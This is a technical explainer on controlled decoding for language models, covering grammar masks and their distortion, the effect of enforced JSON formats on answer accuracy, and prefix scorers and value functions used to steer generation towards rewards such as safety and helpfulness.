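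After ten steps on a set of formula-writing problems, the three variants cut the KL divergence by average factors of 2.1 to 5.1 relative to masking. These factors are rough, because the researchers measured the distance from the base model's probabilities for the strings they had seen, not from the exact target. In a more informative practical test, they used 100 generated scripts to start an automatic bug-finding program on SQLite and measured how much of SQLite's code it ran in an hour. Scripts generated with masking reached 28.3% of the code's branches, those from ASAp 29.9%, and those from the best MCMC variant 33.7%. Among the MCMC variants, those closest to the correct distribution reached slightly less code, because matching the base model helps only as far as its probabilities suit the task.

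The parser-based correction, SHIM, makes its estimates in advance. Özgü and colleagues had Mistral 7B write 1,000 unmasked responses for each grammar and labelled every token by whether the finished response was valid. They then fitted a small model to predict that label from the candidate token and the parser's state, which records where the text stands in the grammar. During decoding, the software multiplies each permitted token's probability by the prediction and rescales. The mask still applies, so validity is guaranteed even when a prediction is wrong.

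On 14 grammars for short logical formulas, a simple version of SHIM had an average KL divergence of 0.038, compared with 0.165 for masking, and did better than masking on 12 of them. It took 2.5 seconds per response, against 3.0 for masking, probably because it led to fewer long, forced endings. ASAp took 16.6 seconds and had a higher average divergence than masking, but the researchers stopped it at 100 samples, well short of the thousands it can need. Longer runs weren't practical because ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one sample on a full grammar for SQL, the database query language. The evidence for SHIM on SQL is thin, covering only four queries, and plain masking remained the closest on one of them.

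| Method | How it works | Reported cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Discards invalid responses | About 250 attempts per valid SQLite script | Exact |
| ASAp | Lowers its estimate of V after each dead end | 16.6 seconds per response, against 3.0 for masking | Worse than masking after 100 samples |
| AdapTrack | Goes back and changes earlier tokens | 20% to 60% more model calls than masking | Right function name 50.6% of the time, against 11.0% for masking |
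| Approximately Aligned Decoding | Goes back, keeping part of the text | Less resampling than exact methods | Some distortion remains |
| MCMC | Rewrites a masked response repeatedly | Up to ten rewrites per response | 33.7% of SQLite's branches, against 28.3% for masking |
| SHIM | Multiplies by a learned estimate of V | 1,000 samples and up to five minutes' fitting per grammar | Divergence 4 to 5 times lower than masking |

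SHIM's setup is easily worthwhile for a service that uses the same schema for thousands of requests. For a rule that someone will use once, rejection sampling is the obvious method to try first, and a few dozen unmasked samples will show whether it's practical.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to suit the grammar. After this training, taking the most likely permitted token at each step scored 9.8 points higher on average across three tasks, with no extra computation per response. But the training changes the model's weights, and a new rule may need another round of it.

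### Does a required format make answers worse?

Besides causing distortion, a mask may worsen answers by forcing the model straight into a format before it can work through the problem. Tam and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that models reasoned worse in formats such as JSON than in free text. The company dottxt, which makes masking software, objected that the two settings weren't comparable. Moving the reasoning into JSON changes both the prompt and the form of the reasoning, so a drop in accuracy isn't necessarily due to the mask.

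Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, compared asking for JSON in the prompt with using a mask to enforce a schema that had room only for the answer. Each of three models with under two billion parameters answered the same 1,000 short problems both ways, on subjects such as arithmetic and tracking objects. The mask raised the share of valid responses from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

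Those figures include right answers in broken JSON. When Ray counted only answers that a program could use, the gap almost closed, at 12.0% without the mask and 11.0% with it. The gap shrank because many right answers given without the mask were not in valid JSON. In arithmetic, 32.2% of answers without the mask were right, but only 3.3% were right and in valid JSON. The models may have been writing out their working where the format didn't allow it. With the mask, 5.3% of arithmetic answers were right and in valid JSON, so the mask helped slightly when a program needed JSON.

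The average also hides opposite results. Both Qwen models gave fewer usable answers under the mask, and the larger one lost 12.6 points. SmolLM2, which was bad at producing JSON from a prompt, gave more of them.

Ray had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 requests into calendar entries, with and without the mask. Every response was valid JSON in both cases, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. Of the 104 failures under the mask, 102 were wrong only in the duration. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

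Nguyen and colleagues also kept the prompt and expected format the same and changed only the mask. They tested ten models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. One task was to join the last letters of four names. The models reasoned freely before answering in JSON, and the mask applied only to the JSON.

Enforcing the format alone made little difference, because most models already followed it. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% with or without enforcement. The researchers then added a rule that the answer must be exactly four letters. This raised Llama's score by 17.4 points to 71.0%, and every other model gained at least one point. The rule helped when a model had reasoned correctly but copied the result incorrectly. In one case, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya". With the rule, it answered "oyaa".

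| Test | Same in both conditions | What changed | Correct before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, short problems | Models and problems | Schema enforced by a mask, not just requested | 19.7% → 11.0% |
| Ray, short problems, usable answers only | Models and problems | Schema enforced by a mask, not just requested | 12.0% → 11.0% |
| Ray, calendar entries | Model, requests and required fields | Schema enforced by a mask, not just requested | 91.5% → 48.0% |
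| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Prompt and expected format | Mask for the format | 53.6% → 53.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Prompt and expected format | Mask for the format and for four letters | 53.6% → 71.0% |

Some of the other gains in Nguyen and colleagues' tests reflect the scoring more than the model's reasoning. When Gemma 2 9B had to reason inside JSON on the school maths problems, its score rose from 0% without a mask to 86.7% with one. Without the mask, it produced readable JSON only 0.2% of the time. The scoring rejected JSON wrapped in code-block marks, which many programs strip automatically, so more lenient software might have recovered part of the gain without a mask.

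Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking an answer can't make it less likely to be correct, provided that the prompt and the reasoning before it stay the same and the mask permits the correct answer. Write Z for the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step. Masking divides by Z at every step, so a permitted string y of T tokens has the probability

p_mask(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

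No Z is larger than one, so p_mask(y) is never smaller than p(y). Masking can still distort the distribution, as it does in the five-bit example. The string 10110 keeps its probability of 1/32 under the mask, but the exact correction would have raised it to 1/17. The mask instead gave all the probability of the invalid strings to 00000.

Given the proof, masking itself is unlikely to have caused Ray's calendar result. Without the schema, 183 of the 200 entries were valid and correct. A mask that permitted those entries couldn't have made them less likely if the prompt was the same. So either the prompts differed or the mask was stricter than the test of validity, for instance by requiring the fields in one order. SmolLM2's accuracy also changed when Ray ran the same schema on a different serving program, so software differences clearly matter.

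Some masks are too strict. StarCoder2 7B solved 56.7% of a set of programming problems without a mask but 52.1% with one that enforced type rules. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to limitations of the checker. A simple precaution is to collect valid responses the model wrote without the mask and confirm that the mask would have permitted each one.

Overall, the evidence favours Nguyen and colleagues on the effect of the mask itself. The earlier warnings still matter to product developers, who often change the prompt, format and mask together and may leave the model no room to reason.

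### Valid JSON with wrong values

With large models, wrong values are now a bigger problem than broken JSON. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a JSON schema. The sources were encyclopedia passages, scanned documents and meeting recordings, all converted to text so that the test didn't depend on how well a model handles images or audio.

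The 17 models with the highest overall scores returned JSON that fitted the schema 93.9% to 99.3% of the time, but no model got more than 80.4% of the individual values right. The best model returned a completely correct object for only about half the questions. The best score for values was 83.0% on encyclopedia text, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts, which were much longer.

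A value has to match the reference answer exactly, so "United States" gets no credit where the reference is "American", and a correct list in the wrong order can score zero. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could. They work for the company behind Interfaze-Beta, which ranked sixth. The gap between fitting the schema and getting the values right is still too wide for the scoring and reasoning choices to explain easily, and better formatting would close little of it. GPT-5.4 already fitted the schema 99.3% of the time but got 79.8% of values right, so a perfect mask could have repaired fewer than one response in a hundred.

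### Letting the model reason before the format applies

The most useful precaution is to leave the mask off while the model works on the problem. Nguyen and colleagues let the model write without the mask until it produced the token that normally ends a response or reached 600 tokens. The software then turned on the mask, and the model wrote its answer as JSON. This added fewer than 15 tokens to a response. Sending the reasoning to a second model for formatting also worked, but nearly doubled the number of tokens.

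The benefit on the four-name task was largest for small models. Both columns below show results with a mask that enforces the format and the four-letter rule.

| Model | Reasoning inside the JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

Qwen3-8B is an exception, but on the school maths problems free reasoning did at least as well for all nine models tested. Ray found the same pattern in a smaller study of four models. Accuracy was 26.8% when the schema had room only for the answer, 36.5% when it also had a field for the reasoning, and 40.7% when the models reasoned first and formatted afterwards.

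If the software has to receive a single JSON object, the schema should put the reasoning field before the answer field. The model writes from left to right, so if the answer field came first, it would commit to an answer before reasoning. Forcing the reasoning into a set form is riskier. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, but one model did 6.6% worse on competition mathematics.

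The prompt should describe the same format that the mask enforces. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then used a mask that blocked those two words and permitted only others, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B still classified the reviews fairly well, but its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%.

A rule about the answer's format is worth adding when the task fixes that format, as with the four letters, but the rule has to allow every correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the school maths answers to whole numbers of zero or more, which suits that set of problems. If the correct answer were a shopping bill of $12.50, the same schema would exclude it, and the model's wrong answer would still pass every format check.

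## Scoring an unfinished response

A mask needs only a rule that determines whether a token can still lead to valid text, but objectives like safety and helpfulness have no such rule because they depend on the finished response.

A useful score for an unfinished response has to be a forecast of how the text will end. Suppose a user asks how to make a stronger cleaner, and the response begins, "Some websites recommend mixing bleach with ammonia." That sentence is dangerous on its own, but the response is good advice if the next sentence is "Never do this, because the mixture gives off a poisonous gas." A response can also open with a polite refusal and then give the instructions anyway.

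The value function V is that forecast, and researchers either approximate it or use a different score in its place.

| Source of the score | Training data | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|
| A full-response reward model, applied to the prefix | Pairs of finished responses | One reward-model call per candidate token |
| A scorer trained on the final outcome | Finished responses, each with a label or reward | A small classifier, run on each candidate |
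| A scorer trained on the next token's estimate | Finished responses with rewards, plus the base model's probabilities | As little as one scorer call |
| Completing the text and scoring the result | None beyond the reward model's | One continuation per candidate |
| A reward model that scores token by token | Pairs of finished responses | One reward-model call |
| A small classifier on internal states | Usually the base model's own responses, with a label or reward | Very little |

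### Treating the prefix as a finished response

The simplest approach is to give the unfinished text to an ordinary reward model. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, did this in four steps:

1. Take the k tokens that the base model considers most likely.
2. Add each one to the prefix and have the reward model score the result.
3. Multiply that reward by the steering strength (λ) and add it to the base model's own score for the token.
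4. Choose the token with the highest total, or sample according to the totals.

The ARGS reward model scored the preferred response higher in 74.58% of held-out pairs. With LLaMA 7B and ten candidates per token, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over always taking the most likely token. Because the same reward model both steered the output and measured the result, a comparison by GPT-4 is better evidence. GPT-4 rated the ARGS response as good as or better than the baseline response 64.33% of the time, though counting ties this way would put two equally good methods above 50%.

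Decoding time grows with the number of candidates. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured 29.5 seconds per response with ten candidates and 54.7 seconds with twenty, with no gain in reward. ARGS remains a common baseline, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) ran it with 25 candidates.

ARGS has no theory to support it. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on finished responses may give a prefix any score. Training only requires the preferred response in each pair to score higher than the other, so it doesn't constrain the scores of unfinished responses. A reward model could fit its training data perfectly and still score every prefix zero. In ARGS, such a model would have no effect until the last token.

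That is an extreme case, and ARGS's gains show that real reward models give some usable signal on partial text. But the signal may measure the wrong thing. In Wang and colleagues' version of ARGS, the software adds the end-of-response token to each candidate before scoring it, so the reward model treats the bleach sentence as a complete answer.

### Training on the final outcome

Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's classifier on prefixes instead. They labelled each finished text by whether it had the desired attribute, then gave every prefix of that text the same label. A 100-token text therefore supplies 100 training examples. If a response about bleach is safe as a whole, its alarming first sentence is also labelled "safe".

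A single label may be misleading, but the average of many labels is useful. Suppose five training responses in the toy example continue with token A, and only one of them turns out acceptable. The training data then contains the same prefix labelled 1 once and 0 four times. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.2, which is the value of A. Mudgal and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, this kind of training leads towards V if the base model wrote the training responses. If people wrote them, the scorer learns how people tend to finish a response with that beginning, and the base model may finish it differently.

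Yang and Klein used forecasting to help GPT-2 complete couplets. Given the first line, the model had to write a second that rhymed, kept to a ten-syllable metre and ended a sentence. They trained three small predictors, one for each requirement, on 10 million samples from GPT-2. Their method, FUDGE, met all three requirements for 44% of 154 opening lines, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for GPT-2 alone. In one couplet, the second line had to rhyme with "fear". "Clear" would have made sense after seven syllables but come too early, so the decoder chose "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

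Many datasets record which of two responses is preferred rather than labeling each one. Rashid and colleagues proposed PARGS for such datasets. It cuts both responses to the same length and trains a reward model to prefer the beginning of the better one, repeating this for many lengths. With ten candidates per token and a reward model about a twentieth of the size of Llama 2 7B, the scoring added 47% to the base model's computation, compared with 900% for best-of-10.

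PARGS assumes that a better response has a better beginning, which is often false. Rashid, Wu and colleagues, who had earlier proposed PARGS, give a counterexample in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025). Prefix P begins the best response in the data and also two poor ones, while prefix Q begins a middling response. The middling response loses to the best one but beats both poor ones, so Q wins two of the three comparisons. PARGS therefore learns to score Q above P, although only P can lead to the best response.

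### Training on the next token's estimate

With outcome labels, a single unlucky ending affects the training of every prefix before it. CD-Q, the method that Mudgal and colleagues introduced, replaces most of those labels with the scorer's own estimates one token later. This works because the value of a prefix is the average value of its possible next tokens. Training minimises

loss = ½ Σₜ ( V(x, y₁…yₜ) − vₜ )²

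where the target vₜ is

- Σ p(z) · V(x, y₁…yₜ z), summed over all next tokens z, if the response is unfinished
- r(x, y), the actual reward, if the response is finished

At each update, training holds the target fixed and moves the estimate towards it. Early in training, the targets are mostly guesses. The first reliable information comes from the rewards of finished responses, and it spreads back through the text one token at a time.

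For the prefix in the toy example, an outcome label is either 0 or 1. The CD-Q target is the average of the four tokens' values, which is 0.46 if the scorer estimates all four correctly. If the scorer mistakenly gives A a value of 0.4, the target rises to 0.56, and training carries part of that error into the prefix's score. CD-Q targets therefore have less random noise than outcome labels, but they can spread the scorer's own errors to earlier prefixes.

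In an experiment on response length, Mudgal and colleagues used both kinds of scorer to predict the length of completed responses. The scorer trained on outcomes gave much noisier predictions than CD-Q, and the researchers suspect that this is why it did worse at choosing between blocks of text.

CD-Q can learn from responses that another model or a person wrote, but computing its training targets requires the base model's probabilities. During decoding, Mudgal and colleagues count one scorer call per token. That count is right if the scorer returns values for every possible next token at once. A scorer that returns only one number has to run separately on each candidate.

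### Completing the text before scoring it

A decoder can avoid scoring partial text by finishing the text first. It takes the most likely next tokens, has a model continue the response from each one, scores the results with an ordinary reward model and keeps the token with the best result. *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) treats decoding as a search of this kind, in which users supply their own reward functions. The reward can be a simple program, such as one that counts how many required words appear, and users don't have to train a new scorer.

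The drawback is the extra computation. For a response of 100 tokens with ten candidates at each step, finishing every candidate means writing about 50,000 extra tokens, while best-of-10 writes 1,000 in total. Most systems therefore look ahead only a short distance. Even so, in *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024) found that look-ahead took 8.62 to 15.35 times as much computation as always choosing the most likely token. A short look-ahead can also stop before the warning about poisonous gas, which leads to the same mistake as in ARGS.

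Nakshatri and colleagues reduced the cost with a small draft model:

1. The draft model writes the next few tokens.
2. The large model checks them all in one pass, and the software keeps those before the first disagreement.
3. The reward function scores the tokens that remain.
4. If the large model agreed with enough of the draft and the reward is high enough, the software adds all these tokens to the response at once.
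5. Otherwise, the large model chooses the next token or tokens, and the draft model writes the look-aheads used to test them.

This method was 2.2 to 12.15 times faster than ordinary look-ahead. It met the constraints more often than always taking the most likely token did, by up to 10.1 percentage points on harmless dialogue and up to 20.9 points when writing a sentence using a given set of words.

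One sampled completion is still a weak forecast. Suppose the decoder in the toy example completes A once and B once. In 48% of cases, only B's completion is acceptable, so the decoder correctly ranks B higher. The two completions tie in 44% of cases, and the decoder wrongly ranks A higher in the remaining 8%. Sampling more completions per token would improve the ranking but require proportionally more computation.

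### Who writes the rest of the response?

A controller normally keeps steering after each choice, but V does not account for this later steering. In an example from Rashid and colleagues' 2025 paper, the base model continues prefix P with a response worth 6 half the time and one worth −6 the other half. After prefix Q, it always writes a response worth 4. V is therefore 0 for P and 4 for Q, so a decoder using V favours Q, even though a controller that steered well after P could get a response worth 6.

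In *Transfer Q*, Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) score each unfinished candidate by having a different model complete it. They use a model already fine-tuned for the objective, or one fine-tuned for a related objective and then apply a correction. The score then reflects how a model aligned with the objective would continue the text. Their method achieved up to 1.45 times the average reward of controlled decoding with V, and a win-tie rate of up to 67.34% as judged by GPT-4.

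The method needs a suitable fine-tuned model, which also supplies the candidate tokens and their starting probabilities. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better starting point rather than from better scores. A user who already has such a model should first test it without steering.

FaRMA (Rashid et al., 2025) scores a prefix by the best response that could follow it. In the paper's example, P gets 6 and Q gets 4. This works less well when the reward is only 1 or 0. Every token in the toy example can lead to an acceptable response, so all four would score 1 and the scores would not help the decoder choose among them.

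The right assumption depends on how reliable the later steering is. If the controller often takes the wrong branch after P, the expected result is closer to 0 than to 6. For a safety objective, V's error is preferable because V doesn't depend on a later correction that may not happen.

### Reward models that score token by token

GenARM, which Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, introduced, changes the form of the reward model. Its reward model has the same structure as a language model and gives every possible next token a probability, p_r. The reward of a finished response is the sum of the logarithms:

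r(x, y) = Σₜ ln p_r( yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁ )

Training on ordinary preference pairs makes the preferred response's total higher than the other's. During decoding, one pass through the reward model scores the entire vocabulary. FaRMA also scores the vocabulary in one pass, and it took an average of 2.99 seconds to write a summary, compared with 19.4 seconds for methods that score candidates separately.

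For a question about dealing with people who disagree, GenARM's reward model gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel". The scores depend on the text before each word, so "cruel" need not get a low score in a warning against cruelty. However, training compares only the total scores of responses, so it provides no direct information about which words should score high or low.

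Xu and colleagues prove that this form of reward can steer a base model towards any distribution of responses that an ordinary reward model could. The proof covers whole responses, but the decoder rescales the probabilities at every token, which, as with masks, can change the relative odds of whole responses. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GenARM did better than earlier decoding methods and about as well as fine-tuning, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters could steer a base model with 70 billion.

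### Classifiers on the model's internal states

The base model has already processed the prefix, so a small classifier can use the resulting hidden states instead of reading the text again. Einbinder and colleagues' safety scorer and the harm predictor in InferenceGuard both work this way. Wang and colleagues' value function also takes hidden states as input. They trained it with next-token targets like CD-Q's, on ten responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The base model generated the responses, and a reward model scored them.

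The method takes little compute, but a classifier generally needs retraining for a new base model, because different models represent text differently. The hidden states also may not hold the needed information in a form that a small classifier can use. PPLM relied on predictors of this kind, and it failed on all 154 of Yang and Klein's couplets. Its predictors of metre and rhyme were very poor, whereas FUDGE's predictors, which take the text itself as input, worked. Metre depends on sound, which is absent from a text model's input, so this result may be weak evidence about safety.

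### How good the scorers are

Mudgal and colleagues made the most direct measurement by testing their scorers on 1,500 pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model | Agreement with people on test data |
|---|---|
| Full-response reward model | 70.9% |
| Prefix scorer trained on outcomes | 62.9% |
| Prefix scorer trained by CD-Q | 63.1% |

The prefix scorers' advantage over guessing was more than a third smaller than the reward model's. This was an easy test because the responses were complete, so the scorers had nothing to forecast. Mudgal and colleagues call good performance on this test necessary but not sufficient. They think noisy training data caused the gap between the scorers and the reward model.

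Comparisons between decoding methods haven't established which scorer is best. In Rashid and colleagues' 2024 tests, average rewards for summaries of forum posts were 0.32 for a decoder using a scorer trained on outcomes, 1.57 for ARGS and 2.36 for PARGS. The methods ranked in the same order on a set of general instructions, though the two lowest averages were almost equal.

Chittepu and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they tested LARA, their method for limiting average harm, with several decoders. CD-Q did best of the token-level methods they compared, and ARGS and PARGS did poorly. They attribute this to what each scorer learns. ARGS applies a reward model to unfinished responses, which it wasn't trained on, and PARGS assumes that if one full response is preferred to another, its prefix is too. CD-Q estimates the expected future reward, which the decoder needs to choose the next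 token.

The explanation agrees with the theory, but their experiment didn't isolate the scorer from other differences between the methods. The two studies also used different versions of controlled decoding, since Rashid and colleagues trained theirs on outcomes. Both groups had to implement methods that others had designed, and Chittepu and colleagues used a language model to help write their CD-Q code because no public version was available. Despite CD-Q's lead, every token-level method scored below the unsteered base model on helpfulness when evaluated with a separate reward model.

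Wang and colleagues trained value functions for Llama3-8B-Instruct, but steering with them failed to clearly improve results on 1,000 prompts from a standard set of helpful and harmless conversations. With one reward model, even weak steering made results worse, and stronger steering made them much worse. With another, the best setting raised the average reward by only 0.06, which they consider indistinguishable from noise. Doubling the training data, changing the learning rate and trying another design for the value function didn't help.

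The same design had worked when Qwen3-8B was the base model, so value functions can work despite this failure. ARGS did improve Llama3-8B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model wrote different kinds of response to the training and test prompts, and that the value function couldn't generalise from one kind to the other. ARGS would avoid this problem because it applies the reward model directly. If they are right, a crude score from a well-trained reward model can be more useful than a badly learned estimate of the correct quantity.

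A scorer can sometimes work with a different base model without being retrained. Mudgal and colleagues used their CD-Q scorer unchanged with two other PaLM 2 models, and it still matched best-of-N. Those models came from the same family as the original, so a scorer may not transfer as well to an unrelated model.

### Checks before relying on a scorer

If a scorer predicts the probability that a response will turn out acceptable, its predictions should match how often that happens. To test this, the base model writes responses to prompts that weren't used in training. Each response is cut at several points, such as after 10, 50 and 100 tokens, and the base model finishes each prefix 20 times. Prefixes that score 0.8 should average about 16 acceptable endings out of 20. Each position should be checked separately because the outcome is often obvious late in a response, and good predictions there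 can hide poor ones near the start, where the decoder's choices have the most effect. Scores from ARGS, PARGS or GenARM aren't probabilities, so the test for them is whether prefixes with higher scores lead to better responses.

A scorer that gave 0.46 to all four tokens in the toy example would be calibrated on average, but it wouldn't help the decoder choose between them. A second test should therefore measure how often the scorer correctly ranks different next tokens after the same prefix.

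The held-out prompts should come from the intended use, because Wang and colleagues' experience suggests that a scorer can fail on new prompts even when the base model stays the same. A useful first step is to run the scorer on finished responses and compare its choices with the reward model's, since a scorer that does badly there is unlikely to do better on half-finished ones. The test set should also include prefixes that look bad but lead to good responses, like the bleach answer, and prefixes that look good but lead to bad ones.

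The last check is whether the scorer is accurate on text that the base model would rarely write. Steering makes unlikely tokens more common, but a scorer trained on the base model's own responses has few examples of them. Of 1,000 training responses that pass through the toy prefix, only about 50 continue with D. In a real vocabulary, a candidate with a probability of one in 100,000 would probably not appear, and its score would be a guess. To test the scorer on such tokens, a developer can insert them, let the base model finish the text and compare the results with the scores. If the scores are too high, the decoder will favour the tokens that were rarest in the scorer's training data, so it should consider fewer candidates.

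## Reweighting tokens and choosing how hard to push

A prefix scorer gives each candidate token a value, and the decoder has to turn those values into probabilities. Reweighting does this by making each token more or less likely according to its value, and the steering strength (λ) sets by how much. If the decoder instead always took the token with the highest value, it would pick D every time in the toy example, which would produce a KL divergence of 3.00 nats from the base model and lose most of the helpfulness.

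### Where the formula comes from

The controlled probabilities q should have a high average value but stay close to the base probabilities p. Write V(z) for the value of the prefix once token z is added. The quantity to maximise is

J(q) = λ · Σ q(z) · V(z) − KL(q ‖ p)

Here λ acts as an exchange rate: one unit of average value is worth λ nats of divergence. Both terms fit under a single sum:

J(q) = −Σ q(z) · ln( q(z) / ( p(z) · exp(λV(z)) ) )

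This would be a negative KL divergence if the numbers p(z) · exp(λV(z)) added up to one. They don't, so we divide each by their total, Z, which gives the distribution

q\*(z) = p(z) · exp(λV(z)) / Z

and turns the objective into J(q) = ln Z − KL(q ‖ q\*). Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. J is therefore largest when q equals q\*, and nowhere else. Mudgal and colleagues proved this for the choice of the next token. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives a general version that also covers whole responses.

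With λ = 2, the toy example works out as follows.

| Token | Base probability | exp(2V) | Product | Controlled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.49 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 3.32 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.15 | 6.05 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.05 | 6.69 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Average V rises from 0.46 to 0.63 at 0.17 nats. Giving all four tokens an equal chance raised it to 0.66 at 0.31 nats, but the formula can reach 0.66 at 0.24 nats.

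Stronger steering brings diminishing returns:

| λ | Average V | KL divergence (nats) | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.19 | 0.41 |

At any strength λ, raising average V by another 0.01 adds about 0.01 × λ nats of KL divergence from the base model, so the same gain adds eight times as much divergence at λ = 8 as at λ = 1.

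The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the scores. When V runs from 0 to 1, a λ of 2 can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e², or 7.4. If a reward model's scores spanned ten points, the same λ could change the odds by a factor of nearly 500 million. The notation is also inconsistent, because Wang and colleagues write the strength as 1/β and Hu and colleagues write it as β.

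The effect of λ also depends on whether the decoder samples a token or takes the most likely one, as Wang and colleagues' decoders do. In the toy example, a decoder that takes the most likely token chooses A until λ reaches about 1.3, then B until 2.3, then C until 22, and D after that. A λ of 1 would not change its choice, while a λ of 2 would make it choose B every time. A λ tuned for sampling can therefore be quite wrong for a decoder that takes the most likely token.

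### The best rule for a whole response

The formula is optimal for one token if the base model then finishes the response alone. A controller usually keeps steering, so the better target is the best distribution over whole responses. The same derivation gives each complete response a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(λr), where r is its reward. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use the rule that follows for a single token, which comes from adding up all the responses that begin with it:

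q(z) ∝ p(z) · E[ exp(λr) | z ]

The token rule averages the reward and then exponentiates, whereas the whole-response rule exponentiates each reward and then averages. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, V is 0.5 and λ is 2. The token rule multiplies the token's probability by exp(2 × 0.5), or 2.72. Under the whole-response rule, half the continuations count as e², or 7.39, and half count as 1, so the factor is their average, 4.19. If every continuation scored 0.5, both rules would give 2.72. The whole-response rule favours tokens with varied outcomes because later steering can make the good outcomes more likely.

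This partly settles the earlier disagreement about who writes the rest of the response. In Rashid and colleagues' example, V favours prefix Q, which always leads to 4, and FaRMA favours prefix P, which leads to 6 or −6 with equal chances. The whole-response rule favours Q at λ = 0.1 and P at λ = 1, because only a strong controller can reliably reach the 6.

For a yes-or-no reward, a decoder can use this rule with an ordinary estimate of V, because the factor simplifies to 1 + V · (e^λ − 1). At λ = 2, the toy probabilities become 0.29, 0.37, 0.26 and 0.09. This is a smaller change than the token rule makes, because the decoder will also steer later tokens. If the values were exact and the decoder steered every remaining token, 86% of responses from this prefix would be acceptable, with a total KL divergence of 0.35 nats from the base model.

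As λ grows, the factor becomes proportional to V, and the rule becomes the exact correction for a mask. Every response would then be acceptable, and the total divergence from the base model would be 0.77 nats. At very high λ, the token rule would choose D every time and diverge by 3.00 nats on this token alone. If the base model then finished the response without steering, the result would still be unacceptable one time in twenty.

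Zhou and colleagues criticise controlled decoding on these grounds, and prove that in some simple cases it fails to maximise the reward or stay close to the base model. Zhang shows that multiplying the token-level steps together gives the whole-response optimum only if the product of their rescaling constants is the same for every response. Mudgal and colleagues themselves call their token-level objective the more restrictive one.

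How much this matters in practice is less clear. Q♯ reached higher accuracy than controlled decoding at a lower KL divergence on school maths problems, but the two did about equally well on an artificial path-finding puzzle. Q♯ also trains its scorer differently, partly on text that the steered model began, which helps with tokens the base model rarely writes, so we can't tell from the maths result how much of the gain came from the formula.

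### Choosing between blocks of text

Few decoders apply the formula to the whole vocabulary. Hu and colleagues score only the ten most likely tokens and give the rest zero probability.

Mudgal and colleagues also tried a coarser method, blockwise control:

1. The base model writes K different continuations of the prefix, each M tokens long.
2. The prefix scorer rates the text at the end of each one.
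3. The decoder keeps the continuation with the highest score and discards the others.
4. The process repeats from the longer prefix until the response ends.

If one block covers the whole response, the method is best-of-N with a prefix scorer ranking the candidates. It has no λ, because K determines how strongly it steers. It also uses only the ranking of the scores, so doubling every score would not change which block it picks.

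Picking the best of a few samples is close to optimal. If the decoder in the toy example draws two tokens and keeps the one with the higher V, average V rises to 0.61 at a KL divergence of 0.14 nats from the base model. The reweighting formula reaches the same average at 0.13 nats.

Divergence builds up with each block. Mudgal and colleagues apply the best-of-N upper bound on divergence to each block. For three blocks with six samples each, the bounds total 2.88 nats, about the same as the 2.93 for best-of-50.

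### The Controlled Decoding experiments

In 2023, Mudgal and colleagues tested their decoders on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. They compared the decoders with best-of-N and with models fine-tuned by the standard methods PPO, DPO and IPO. They plotted each method's results against KL divergence.

| Objective | Token by token | Block by block | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | Better trade-off than fine-tuning | Six samples matched best-of-50 | Level with blocks |
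| Helpful and harmless replies | Little gain over fine-tuning | Substantial gain | Best |
| Better summaries | Not compared | Better than IPO | Best |

The length result in the blockwise column is for CD-Q, the scorer trained on next-token estimates. Blockwise decoding worked with either type of scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the replies in those two tests and the summaries.

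The difference between the objectives probably comes from the scorers. Length is easy to measure, so the main difficulty was predicting it. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the scorers matched people's judgments less often than the reward model used in best-of-N did. When a method uses a weak scorer at every token, the scorer's errors have many chances to affect the output.

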